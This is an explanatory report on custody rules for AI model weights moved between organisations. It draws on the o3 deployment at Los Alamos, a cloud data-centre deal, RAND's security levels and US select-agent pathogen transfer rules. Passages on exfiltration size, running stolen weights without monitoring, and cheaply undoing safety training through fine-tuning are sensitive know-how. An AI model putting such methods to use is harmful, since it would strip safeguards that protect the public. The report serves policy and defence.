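# Custody rules for AI model weights transferred between organisations

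## What changes hands when model weights move

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has a copy of them, along with the model's design and the software that runs it, can operate the model without involving the company that trained it. Developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but they also give copies to other organisations, including cloud companies and government laboratories. Custody rules determine who must approve a transfer, how the copy is moved, who is responsible for it afterwards and how the arrangement ends.

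One of the better documented handovers was in 2025 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs US nuclear weapons. That January, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. On the same day, the laboratory described the plan as an agreement to install the model, and added that Venado would move to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). On August 28 it reported that the model o3 was running on Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The company Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Researchers at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia,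 share the machine.

In *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a 2025 BG2 podcast interview, one of the two heads of OpenAI's developer platform recalled that the company "literally had to bring the weights of the model physically" to the supercomputer, which has no connection to outside networks. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with the weights in locked metal briefcases and an armed escort.

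Less is publicly known about what happened to the weights after their transfer in briefcases. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. Both measures control what scientists do with the model. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory nor NNSA (2025), which issued its own version of the August announcement, said who is responsible for the copy, how many backups exist, who can read the files, whether OpenAI may inspect them or what will happen to them when o3 is obsolete. The OpenAI manager on the podcast said the company has little visibility into what the laboratories do with the model. Automatic records of use exist, but they stay inside the laboratories' own systems.

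It is unclear whether the copy of the weights reached Venado before or after the machine moved to a secure network. Vox dated the move to August, while the laboratory wrote on August 28 that it had happened "earlier this year". If Vox is right, the copy was on the machine for about three months before the network became classified, and the conditions of custody changed considerably without anybody moving the file.

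### Holding a model and querying one

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how to protect weights. RAND estimated that the largest models of the time took up terabytes and expected them to grow. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a single drive that someone could carry in a briefcase, and takes a little under half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit network link. RAND considered this size helpful to defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than a transfer of a few pages. But it helps only if somebody watches or slows the outgoing links, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether slowing them works without too great a burden.

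Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They send text to a server run by the developer or a cloud company and get text back. The server's operator can record requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without any of these controls. RAND judged that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights, and listed only two further needs. One is computing power, which it estimated for 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which an attacker might infer from the weights. Producing the weights costs far more. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

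A holder can also train the model further, compress it or merge it with another model. Each of these produces a derivative, a new set of weights that may keep most of the original's abilities but lack its safeguards.

An organisation can have a private AI service without holding a copy of the model's weights. Sandia, one of the laboratories that share Venado, also set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees the questions or the answers. This protects Sandia's data, but Sandia does not hold the weights because the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Sandia does not hold the weights on Venado either. Three laboratories use o3 there, which does not by itself create three copies, and Sandia's scientists connect to the supercomputer remotely to query a model that Los Alamos holds.

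### The main kinds of transfer

For custody purposes, a transfer is any act that gives another organisation a copy of the weights or the ability to make one. The ability to make a copy matters most for cloud companies. When OpenAI's models run in Azure, the weights have to be on Microsoft's hardware for the service to work. Whether Microsoft's staff could copy them depends on the technical barriers between a machine's operator and the programs on it, and a careful sender treats cloud staff as possible insider threats.

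Delivery to a customer's own machines goes further, because the customer controls the hardware, the network and the building. RAND called this on-premises deployment, "where a separate organization runs the model independently", and counted it among five environments in which weights need protection, along with training, research, the developer's internal use and the public service. OpenAI's manager also called Venado a custom on-premises deployment, and said it took a lot of bespoke engineering to fit the laboratory's hardware and networking.

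Venado is also the example of a transfer to a classified network, where the recipient probably guards the copy better than most companies could. At Los Alamos, people may not bring phones or other electronics near the machine. But classification also prevents the sender from monitoring the copy, because the sender has no connection to the network and may not be entitled to read the logs.

Transfers to evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are harder to document. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a study of how far AI helps novices carry out biological experiments, for which "OpenAI provided AI models and insights into their functionality". That wording could equally describe a delivery of weights or an account on OpenAI's servers. The US government has since announced that a multi-agency task force will test leading models before release, as DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate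 Upcoming Models* reported. Much of this testing requires only queries. Retraining a model or studying its internal workings requires more access, though the developer can sometimes provide it on its own machines. An announcement that a government body has "access" to a model therefore doesn't show whether any weights were transferred.

One unusual arrangement very likely puts copies of Anthropic's Claude models in a data centre owned by a competitor's parent company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic, that February, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. xAI itself runs on a separate machine,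 Colossus 2. Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference (running finished models), according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design couldn't be used*, and inference requires the weights to be in the processors' memory. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quoted Musk as reserving the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison read this as a supply risk for Anthropic, but it is also a custody problem, because if SpaceX takes the machines back, somebody will have to establish that no weights remain on them.

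### Custody, approval and logging

In each of these cases a sender releases a copy and a recipient takes custody of it. Custody is responsibility for where a particular copy is, who can access it and what happens to it. This is narrower than ownership. OpenAI can own o3 and decide how to license it while Los Alamos has custody of the copy on Venado. Custody also involves more than possession, because a custodian has to answer for what administrators, contractors and visiting scientists do with the copy.

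Approval is a decision, made before the copy moves, that a specific recipient may have a specific model for a stated purpose under stated conditions. To be useful later, it must name the person or body that gave it and have a scope that someone can check. OpenAI's January announcement described an agreement to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". That wording is normal for a partnership but too loose for a custody record, which would have to identify the exact version that went into the briefcase.

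Logging means recording events as they happen, such as who opened or copied the files and when a backup ran. Organisations use these logs to maintain a registry of copies, which lists every known copy with its location, custodian and status. Reconciliation means comparing the sender's records with the recipient's, and both with what is on the discs.

Logs are weaker evidence than they look, because the custodian usually writes them on machines it controls, and someone with enough authority over those machines can often switch off or edit the logs. They also miss copies made by routes that nobody thought to monitor. For Venado, according to OpenAI, the laboratory holds the records of its own use. That may be perfectly adequate between a company and a nuclear weapons laboratory, but OpenAI has to rely more on trust in the laboratory than on anything it can check about its copy.

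### RAND's five security levels

People usually describe how well a site protects weights using the scale RAND introduced in 2024. RAND drew on interviews with just over 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined each level by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of RAND's measures for the weights |
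|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Storage on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage; interfaces that make copying hard; sign-off by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output; hardware protection for logs |
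| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, means running the model inside a hardware-protected area that hides it from the machine's operator. RAND's wording gets more cautious towards the top of the scale. A system at the lower levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but did not agree at all about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few tens at most. A transfer makes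 that limit harder to keep because the recipient adds its own administrators.

Later work has mostly extended the scale. In May 2025, Thiergart described in *Security* a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The group now has more than 50 participants and is writing a technical roadmap and a standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first revision of the standard focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware procurement, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's lead author has also called for a national effort towards SL5 (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

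RAND states that it wrote the scale for developers' own security, which limits its use for transfers. A level describes one system, but a transfer puts the same weights into two. RAND did warn that weights remain open to theft, however well they are protected, if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer that reaches SL4 therefore gains little from it after sending the weights to a partner at SL2. A few visible precautions are not enough to establish a level either. Venado's isolation and ban on phones resemble measures from the top of RAND's scale, but SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security, and no outsider can count the layers at Los Alamos.

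### A file compared with a vial

Rules for handing over dangerous things mostly developed around physical objects, and a file differs from an object in ways that matter for custody. Anyone who can read the file can make any number of exact copies. The sender keeps the original, so a transfer adds a holder, whereas selling a machine only replaces one. A thief can copy the file without removing anything, so neither counting the drives nor checking their contents will reveal the theft.

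Recall weakens more than any other custody measure when the thing transferred is model weights rather than a physical object. A lender who gets a borrowed instrument back knows that the borrower no longer has it, but a developer that gets its drive back can't tell from the drive whether the recipient kept a copy. The recipient can sign a statement that it deleted all other copies, and the statement may well be true, but the returned drive doesn't prove it. Once a copy becomes public, recall is no longer possible. RAND counted one such leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

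Pathogens resemble model weights more than most goods do, because they multiply. Plutonium is a poor comparison, since its quantity does not grow in storage and an accountant can compare what came in with what went out and investigate any difference. A laboratory worker who takes a trace of a bacterial culture can grow as much as the laboratory has stored, without changing the number of vials in the freezer. An inspector who counts vials therefore learns little about how much of the organism exists or who has it.

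Model weights are harder to protect than pathogens in some ways and easier in others. Growing a pathogen takes skill, equipment and time, and cultures die or mutate, while copying a file takes minutes and almost no skill. However, a thief needs a good deal of specialised hardware to run a frontier model. A sender can also encrypt the weights and withhold the key, which has no equivalent for pathogens and makes a stolen copy useless for as long as the key stays safe. A recipient can use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file, to confirm that what arrived is exactly what the sender released. The fingerprint cannot show that no other copy exists. To guard against other copies, custodians of weights, like custodians of pathogens, depend on limits on who can reach the material and on records that somebody else can test. United States law already imposes both on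 laboratories that exchange the most dangerous pathogens, and requires federal approval before a shipment leaves.

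## How the United States controls transfers of dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes in Maryland. He claimed to run a laboratory, and the supplier accepted the order. When Harris telephoned to ask why the vials were late, the staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who recovered the vials. Prosecutors could not charge him for possession alone, because having plague bacteria was legal unless he meant to use them as a weapon. He pleaded guilty to fraud in placing the order.

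In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, Congress directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of the most dangerous biological agents. Under the HHS rule, in force from April 1997, a facility had to register before it could send or receive a listed agent, and both sides had to document each shipment on a form. A laboratory that held plague bacteria but did not send or receive listed agents did not have to register. The government therefore knew which laboratories exchanged these agents but had no full list of those that held them.

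The 1996 rule's failure to cover existing stocks became hard to defend after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended control to possession and use. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), an interim rule published that December, set out the new duties, including registration, security risk assessments, training, record keeping and inspections. A registry of model copies that started with new transfers would have the same gap as the 1996 rule, because it would leave out every copy that already existed.

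The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) now jointly run the system as the Federal Select Agent Program. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the programme's list, such as anthrax, Ebola virus or ricin. Separate versions of the regulations cover human, animal and plant health. The human health version is *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its section 73.16 governs transfers.

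### Who may send and receive

An organisation must register before it may possess, use or transfer a select agent. It applies on Form 1, which lists the agents, the people who will have access, the work and the rooms. The programme then inspects the site. The registration certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. Any change, such as a new room or a new project, needs approval first. Each organisation also appoints a Responsible Official, who has authority to act for it and must be physically present at the site, not just available by telephone or video.

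Some senders are exempt from registration. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample can pass it on without a registration certificate, and so can a foreign laboratory if the shipment meets the import rules. The recipient normally must be registered, which is sensible because the transfer creates a new holder.

The government also vets individuals. Nobody may have access to a select agent until HHS or the Agriculture Department approves them, after a security risk assessment by the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. Private organisations and their owners also go through the assessment, but government bodies and public universities do not. The regulation defines access as possession of an agent "or the ability to gain possession". A cloud administrator who could copy a file of model weights would have access to it by the same test, even without opening it.

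The assessment is an electronic records check for specific legal bars, so it catches people who have a record. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 4,210 approvals and 18 people whom the check barred. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, and six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison. Four appealed unsuccessfully. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, employers must also assess whether a person is suitable, both before access begins and for as long as it lasts. They must also have procedures for staff to report worrying incidents involving themselves or their colleagues.

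### One shipment from request to confirmation

Suppose a university wants plague bacteria from a state laboratory, and both hold certificates that cover plague. As the recipient, the university starts the process by filling in the first section of Form 2. The university's Responsible Official names the sender, the carrier, each agent requested and the scientist who will be responsible for the material. According to the form's instructions, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins*, the university must be registered for every listed agent before CDC or APHIS can authorise the transfer.

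One of the two agencies then decides. Section 73.16 sets no deadline for the decision, but it limits an authorisation to 30 calendar days and voids it immediately if any fact behind it changes, such as either side's certificate. Each authorisation covers only one transfer, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains. Several packages can share an authorisation only if they leave on the same day.

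The form is less precise about what the agency approves. The university asks for an agent by its name in the regulations, in this case *Yersinia pestis*. The sender enters the strain only after authorisation, in the second section, and may leave it blank if it is unknown. The agency therefore approves a species, although strains can differ a good deal in how dangerous they are. OpenAI's announcement about Venado was similarly imprecise.

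At the state laboratory, someone with federal approval packs the vials in a leakproof container, then in leakproof secondary packaging, which must contain absorbent material if the contents are liquid, and then in a rigid outer box. The sender records the number of containers, their total volume, who packed them and how, and the tracking number. The sender must also tell someone at the university to expect the shipment, and record that person's name, the date and the method of contact. One copy of this section goes in the box and another to CDC or APHIS before the box leaves.

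For the purposes of Form 2, the university receives a package when an approved person opens it under suitable containment and checks the contents against the sender's list, not when it reaches the mail room. If an agent is missing, or the box contains one that is not on the list, the form's instructions require the university to notify the programme immediately and submit Form 3, the report of a theft, loss or release. Under the FAQ, the recipient can instead explain clerical mistakes in the programme's electronic system. The university has two business days after receipt to submit the third section of Form 2, which completes the transfer.

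If a package has not arrived within 48 hours of its expected delivery time, or arrives so damaged that some of the agent may have escaped, the university must immediately tell the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) adds that a written report on Form 3 must follow within seven calendar days. The recipient needs the dispatch notice to know that a package is late. Because the 48 hours run from the expected delivery time, nearly five days can pass before anyone has to report a box stolen on the first day of a three-day journey.

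If the carrier holds the box or sends it back because of faulty paperwork, the sender should notify the programme and the recipient immediately. An organisation that receives a select agent it did not request should inform the programme within 24 hours.

A completed Form 2 is fairly good evidence of what was shipped, because the sender and recipient make separate statements about the contents and the regulator holds both. In the electronic system, each registered side can read the other's sections but cannot edit them, so neither can change the other's account to match its own. OpenAI is not known to have evidence this good for Venado.

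The form is much weaker evidence about the organism once it has been unpacked, and the regulation's inventory rules reflect this. A laboratory must record the initial and current quantity of a toxin, which does not multiply. For a living agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record how many containers it acquired, where they are and who moved them, but it need not keep a running total by weight or volume.

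### Movements that need no federal approval

The programme's guidance lists which movements need Form 2:

| Movement | Form 2? | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Between two registered organisations | Yes | |
| From an unregistered organisation to a registered one | Yes | |
| Import into the United States | Yes | |
| Export from the United States | No | Export licence from the Commerce Department |
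| Between registered investigators at one institution | No | Internal record and chain-of-custody papers |
| From an unregistered to a registered area of one institution | Yes | |
| Toxin below the regulated amount | No | Sender documents the recipient's identity and legitimate need |
| Weakened strain on the programme's list of exclusions | No | |
| Diagnostic specimen, before anyone identifies an agent in it | No | |
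| Diagnostic specimen, after identification | Yes | |
| Sample for testing a laboratory's proficiency | No | If it contains an agent, a report to the programme seven days ahead |

Most of these exemptions are easy to justify. A clinic cannot ask permission to send anthrax before identifying it. The exempt amount of a toxin depends on its potency, and for each investigator it is 1,000 milligrams of ricin but only one milligram of botulinum toxin. An exemption can fail, however, if the facts it relies on are wrong. Killed pathogens are also outside the rules, and Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent out live anthrax that it believed was dead.

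The exemption for movements within an institution leaves a larger gap. A scientist can give plague bacteria to a colleague without telling the programme if the same certificate covers both scientists, and one certificate can cover a group of buildings. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because the colleague has passed the same FBI check, the programme has approved the rooms, and requiring a federal form for every internal transfer would slow the work for little gain in safety. The institution must still record the agent, quantity, date, giver and receiver, and keep that record for three years.

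But the institution writes and keeps this record itself. The programme sees it only by asking for it or inspecting the site, and if nobody made the record, no one outside the institution has a second account that could expose the omission. The Code of Federal Regulations partly addresses this by requiring a full inventory audit of the stored agents concerned when a collection moves, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. A similar exemption for model weights would be riskier, because a cloud company with a single approval could copy the weights to many machines, teams and buildings without anyone outside the company knowing.

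### The gap at the courier's collection

The second gap is between packing and pickup. The programme's oversight lasts until an approved person has packed the agent and the package is ready for a courier. After that, the Department of Transportation's rules on hazardous materials apply. Under the guidance, transport begins when the carrier takes physical possession, so on that wording neither regime fully covers a package awaiting pickup. The regulation avoids this gap on paper by starting transport as soon as the package is ready. That doesn't make the waiting package any safer, although the sender's security plan must cover shipping.

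At this stage, the package is protected mostly by being hard to pick out. Its label identifies it as a dangerous infectious substance but not as a select agent, so it can wait among an organisation's other parcels without chain-of-custody papers. The FAQ calls this being "lost in the crowd", and the same approach applies at the destination until the intended recipient collects the package. This is a reasonable defence against an opportunistic thief, but a much weaker one against an employee who has seen the tracking number.

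A scientist who carries a vial to another laboratory by hand needs federal approval for access to select agents. A commercial carrier is instead regulated under transport law and needs a registration number from the transport department. The programme requires a commercial carrier for imports. The transport department also sets its own reporting deadlines, requiring a telephone call within 12 hours for fire, breakage, spillage or suspected contamination and a written report within 30 days for any unintentional release. Two agencies can therefore receive separate reports about the same damaged box on different timetables.

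The programme still receives notice from the sender before the shipment leaves and confirmation from the recipient afterwards. If the confirmation does not come, its staff know whom to ask.

### What the programme's figures show

The latest annual report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024 and was released in September 2025. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the programme and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. The programme authorised 231 transfers that year. Organisations cancelled 47 of them before shipping, and three had not yet shipped by the end of December. The remaining 181, plus seven shipments authorised in 2023, make up the 188 transfers that the programme counted as having taken place. The programme can therefore account for each authorisation it issued in 2024, at least in its records.

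There were 463 authorisations in 2015, twice as many as in 2024. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 to 230 over the same period, but this explains only part of the drop, since authorisations per organisation also fell, from about 1.6 to 1.0 a year. The figures do not show whether laboratories needed fewer samples, found other ways to get them or gave up on projects because of the paperwork.

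Organisations reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts in 2024. A release is an incident, such as a needlestick or a spill, that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the primary containment barriers. None of the releases caused illness. According to the programme, since it began in 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and there have been no reported illnesses among the general public from that work. This is a good record, but it comes from the body responsible for it, and nobody knows what would have happened under the 1996 rule.

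Of the 273 releases, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, which typically encounter these agents in patients' samples. After releases, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and 876 of them worked at unregistered laboratories. Form 2 could not have prevented most of these exposures, because people were handling specimens before anyone knew what was in them.

In one of the nine losses, the organisation later found the material. The programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping problems, including cases in which someone had used or destroyed the agent without updating the inventory. That is probably right for most of them, but it is hard to confirm, because an empty place in a freezer looks the same whether a technician sterilised the vial or took it home. The explanation often has to rest on people's memories or on other records from the same laboratory. The figures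 would also omit any theft of only a trace of an agent.

Trends in the figures are also hard to interpret. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted 83 reports from February 2003 to December 2006. There were 282 in 2024 alone. Laboratories may have had more accidents or become much better at reporting them, and the counts are not enough to tell which. Changes to the list of agents also distort the comparison. Three species of *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people, were the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024. They are no longer on the list, so later totals could fall without any laboratory becoming safer.

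Some material was never recorded. In September 2026 CDC published a notice about select agents found in places not registered to hold them. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Some samples had belonged to scientists who left without handing them to anyone, others had obsolete names on their labels, and some had been unused since decades before the rules existed. The true number is very likely higher, because the agencies did not track discoveries consistently and undiscovered samples cannot be counted. CDC has proposed a separate Form 6 for reporting these discoveries. A forgotten backup of a model's weights would pose the same kind of problem, and would be much harder to find by accident than a vial in a freezer.

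### What the rules cost laboratories

Some organisations wait years for registration. The programme approved seven new applications in 2024, of which one dated from 2019, one from 2022 and four from 2023. Four others from earlier years were still under review at the end of December. Some of the delay may have come from applicants finishing their buildings or correcting faults, rather than from the programme.

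Registered laboratories also need permission to change their plans. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four for each organisation, and 551 of them changed the description of previously approved work. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would have to ask a regulator before a recipient could use a model for a different project.

CDC estimated in a notice that the paperwork takes 8,919 hours a year, according to Learn Laws. That is 5,416 hours more than the previous estimate, partly because CDC corrected figures that had been too low. The new total averages about 39 hours, or one working week, for each of 230 organisations, though unregistered laboratories do some of the work. Paperwork is only part of the burden. About half the registered organisations have Tier 1 agents, which require three security barriers, an intrusion alarm, and either a response by guards or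 police within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. Every registered organisation must also hold drills each year and retrain its staff.

There is less evidence about whether the rules have driven scientists away. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registration. The three that did so in 2024 all said they no longer needed to work with select agents, but a laboratory that had found the work too expensive could give the same answer.

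*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, using a bacterium outside the rules as a control. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and collaboration between organisations spread, although authors left the field at a higher rate than in the control group. The main loss was in efficiency, as each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. Some of that increase may have come from the surge of money into biodefence after 2001, since the number of papers rarely grows in proportion to a sudden rise in funding. The study also does not separate the cost of transfer approvals from that of guards, alarms and background checks.

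## Deciding which models and copies the rules cover

The select agent rules list what they cover by name, so a laboratory that has identified the organism in a vial can look up whether it needs federal approval to send it. Custody rules for model weights have no such list, so whoever writes them must first decide which models are dangerous enough to justify the extra work, and then which of the many files developers make from a model count as copies of it.

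### Thresholds by compute, capability or name

Legislators have mostly decided which models to cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, is 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

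A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, without relying on anyone's opinion about what the model might do. But compute doesn't measure danger. As training methods improve, later models reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so models as dangerous as the ones that prompted a fixed threshold gradually come to fall below it.

Capability thresholds depend on testing a model directly for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Anthropic applied one in May 2025, when it tightened security around the weights of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Acting on doubt was sensible, because such tests show only what the testers managed to get out of the model. However, custody rules that depend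 on testing a finished model may come too late, because copies may already be in several places by the end of training. The developer also often designs the tests and judges the results itself.

A named list avoids arguments about coverage. HHS decides what goes on its list by weighing how much harm exposure does, how contagious the agent is and whether treatments exist, as it explained in the Federal Register (2017). But changing a list can be slow, and most models stay at the frontier for less than two years. In February 2015 HHS asked the public whether to remove six agents, including three species of *Brucella*, and in January 2017 it decided to leave the list unchanged for the time being. The *Brucella* species have since come off the list, but the other three agents were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. Additions can be quicker. HHS used an interim rule in September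 2016 to add a close relative of anthrax, but it mistakenly left the name off a second list, of agents that need immediate notification, and took four months to correct this.

The three thresholds work better in sequence than as alternatives. A compute threshold can determine which models need testing, and every model above it should be covered until the results arrive, because copies start to spread before the tests finish. The capabilities found in testing then determine whether the model stays covered. A list can record the outcome so that a cloud company doesn't have to repeat the assessment. This works only if the list identifies exact versions by fingerprint, not by a product name such as o3. A model below the compute threshold should still be covered if tests find a dangerous ability, since a small model can learn a great deal from a larger one.

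### Open weights and distillation

One objection to guards and approvals is that they are expensive and only delay public access to equally good models. Even if a developer guards its best model perfectly, another company may publish the weights of one that is just as good a few months later. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were still only some months behind.

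The pathogen rules face a similar problem. Anthrax lives in soil and infects livestock and wild animals around the world, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018). The regulations exclude any agent in its natural environment but control the same organism once it is in a laboratory. That makes sense because a ready culture saves a would-be attacker the work of finding, isolating and growing one. Published weights save an attacker the equivalent work, so this reasoning only partly applies to AI models. Once an open model can do a particular dangerous task as well as a guarded one, custody of the guarded model does little to reduce that danger.

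The case for custody therefore rests on the months before an open model catches up, which can be valuable if defenders use them. A developer whose model finds serious software flaws can give software makers a head start on repairs, but a thief who took the weights in the first week would eliminate that head start. The benefit is less certain in biology because a new vaccine usually takes longer than a few months to develop and distribute, although DNA suppliers could tighten their screening sooner. Each model's lead is temporary, but its successor is ahead again, so a rule that always covers the newest models preserves the lead for as long as new models keep outperforming open ones.

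If the benefit of custody rules is time, they should stop covering a model once open models catch up with it. A US export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May took roughly this approach. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. General benchmarks are a poor guide to when an open model has caught up, because it may match a closed one in mathematics and still lag in virology, or the reverse. Both models need to take the same dangerous-capability tests. Approvals also have to be quick. Some laboratories have waited years for registration to hold select agents, and if approving a transfer of weights took that long, open models would catch up first and the rules would in practice ban transfers.

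Distillation gets around custody rules because no copy of the weights is transferred. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. On difficult competition problems in mathematics, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47%.

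DeepSeek's result shows that guarding weights can't by itself keep a model's abilities from spreading, although DeepSeek was distilling its own model, with no one trying to stop it, and the result concerned mathematics rather than laboratory skill. An outsider who wants to distil a hosted model has to send it a very large number of questions, which the operator may notice and cut off. Someone who holds the weights faces no such check. They can also read the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which hosted services usually withhold and which teaches a student model more than the text alone. Distillation is therefore a reason to be more careful about who receives a copy. A student model contains none of the original's weights, so it doesn't count as a derivative under the custody rules. The sender has to cover student models in the terms of the transfer, and a capability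 threshold would cover any that turned out to be dangerous.

### Checkpoints, fragments and derivatives

Training, testing and running a single model produces many files. Treating each as a full copy would overload the registry with entries, but covering only the finished model would leave out files that are just as dangerous.

Developers save checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, throughout training so that they can resume after a crash. Early checkpoints are weak and the developer soon overwrites many of them, so there is a fair argument for leaving them out of the registry while they stay inside the training cluster. Late checkpoints are nearly the finished model, and may be more dangerous if saved before safety training, because they have not learned to refuse harmful requests. A checkpoint that leaves the developer should be subject to the same test as the final model. If nobody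 has tested it, it should count as covered once its training has passed the compute threshold.

The case for exempting compressed versions is weaker. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks a two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, which makes it easier to steal and usually preserves most of its abilities. Harsher compression can destroy abilities, but a developer seeking an exemption on those grounds can test the compressed model and show that they are gone.

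Fine-tuned and merged models are full derivatives, equivalent to genetically modified pathogens. Under the pathogen rules, a listed agent remains covered after modification, and the list has a separate entry for hybrids made by adding virulence genes from the SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19. The main argument against the same default for models is that there would be too many versions. A customer might retrain a model every week to handle invoices, and nobody gains if a regulator has to approve each one. Derivatives could instead inherit the parent's status automatically, so that the custodian records them but needs fresh approval only when one leaves the organisation.

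The regulations allow exclusions for weakened strains. The holder applies with scientific evidence, HHS decides in writing, and the Federal Select Agent Program publishes the exclusion. The exclusion lapses if anybody restores or enhances the strain's virulence, a condition that the program's *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* repeats. A developer could seek a similar exclusion for a version of a model from which it had removed dangerous knowledge. But restoring that knowledge may be cheap. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models, including one with 70 billion weights, on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Removing knowledge may prove more durable than training a model to refuse, but the exclusion should depend on how much it would cost to reverse the weakening, and the applicant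 should have to measure that cost.

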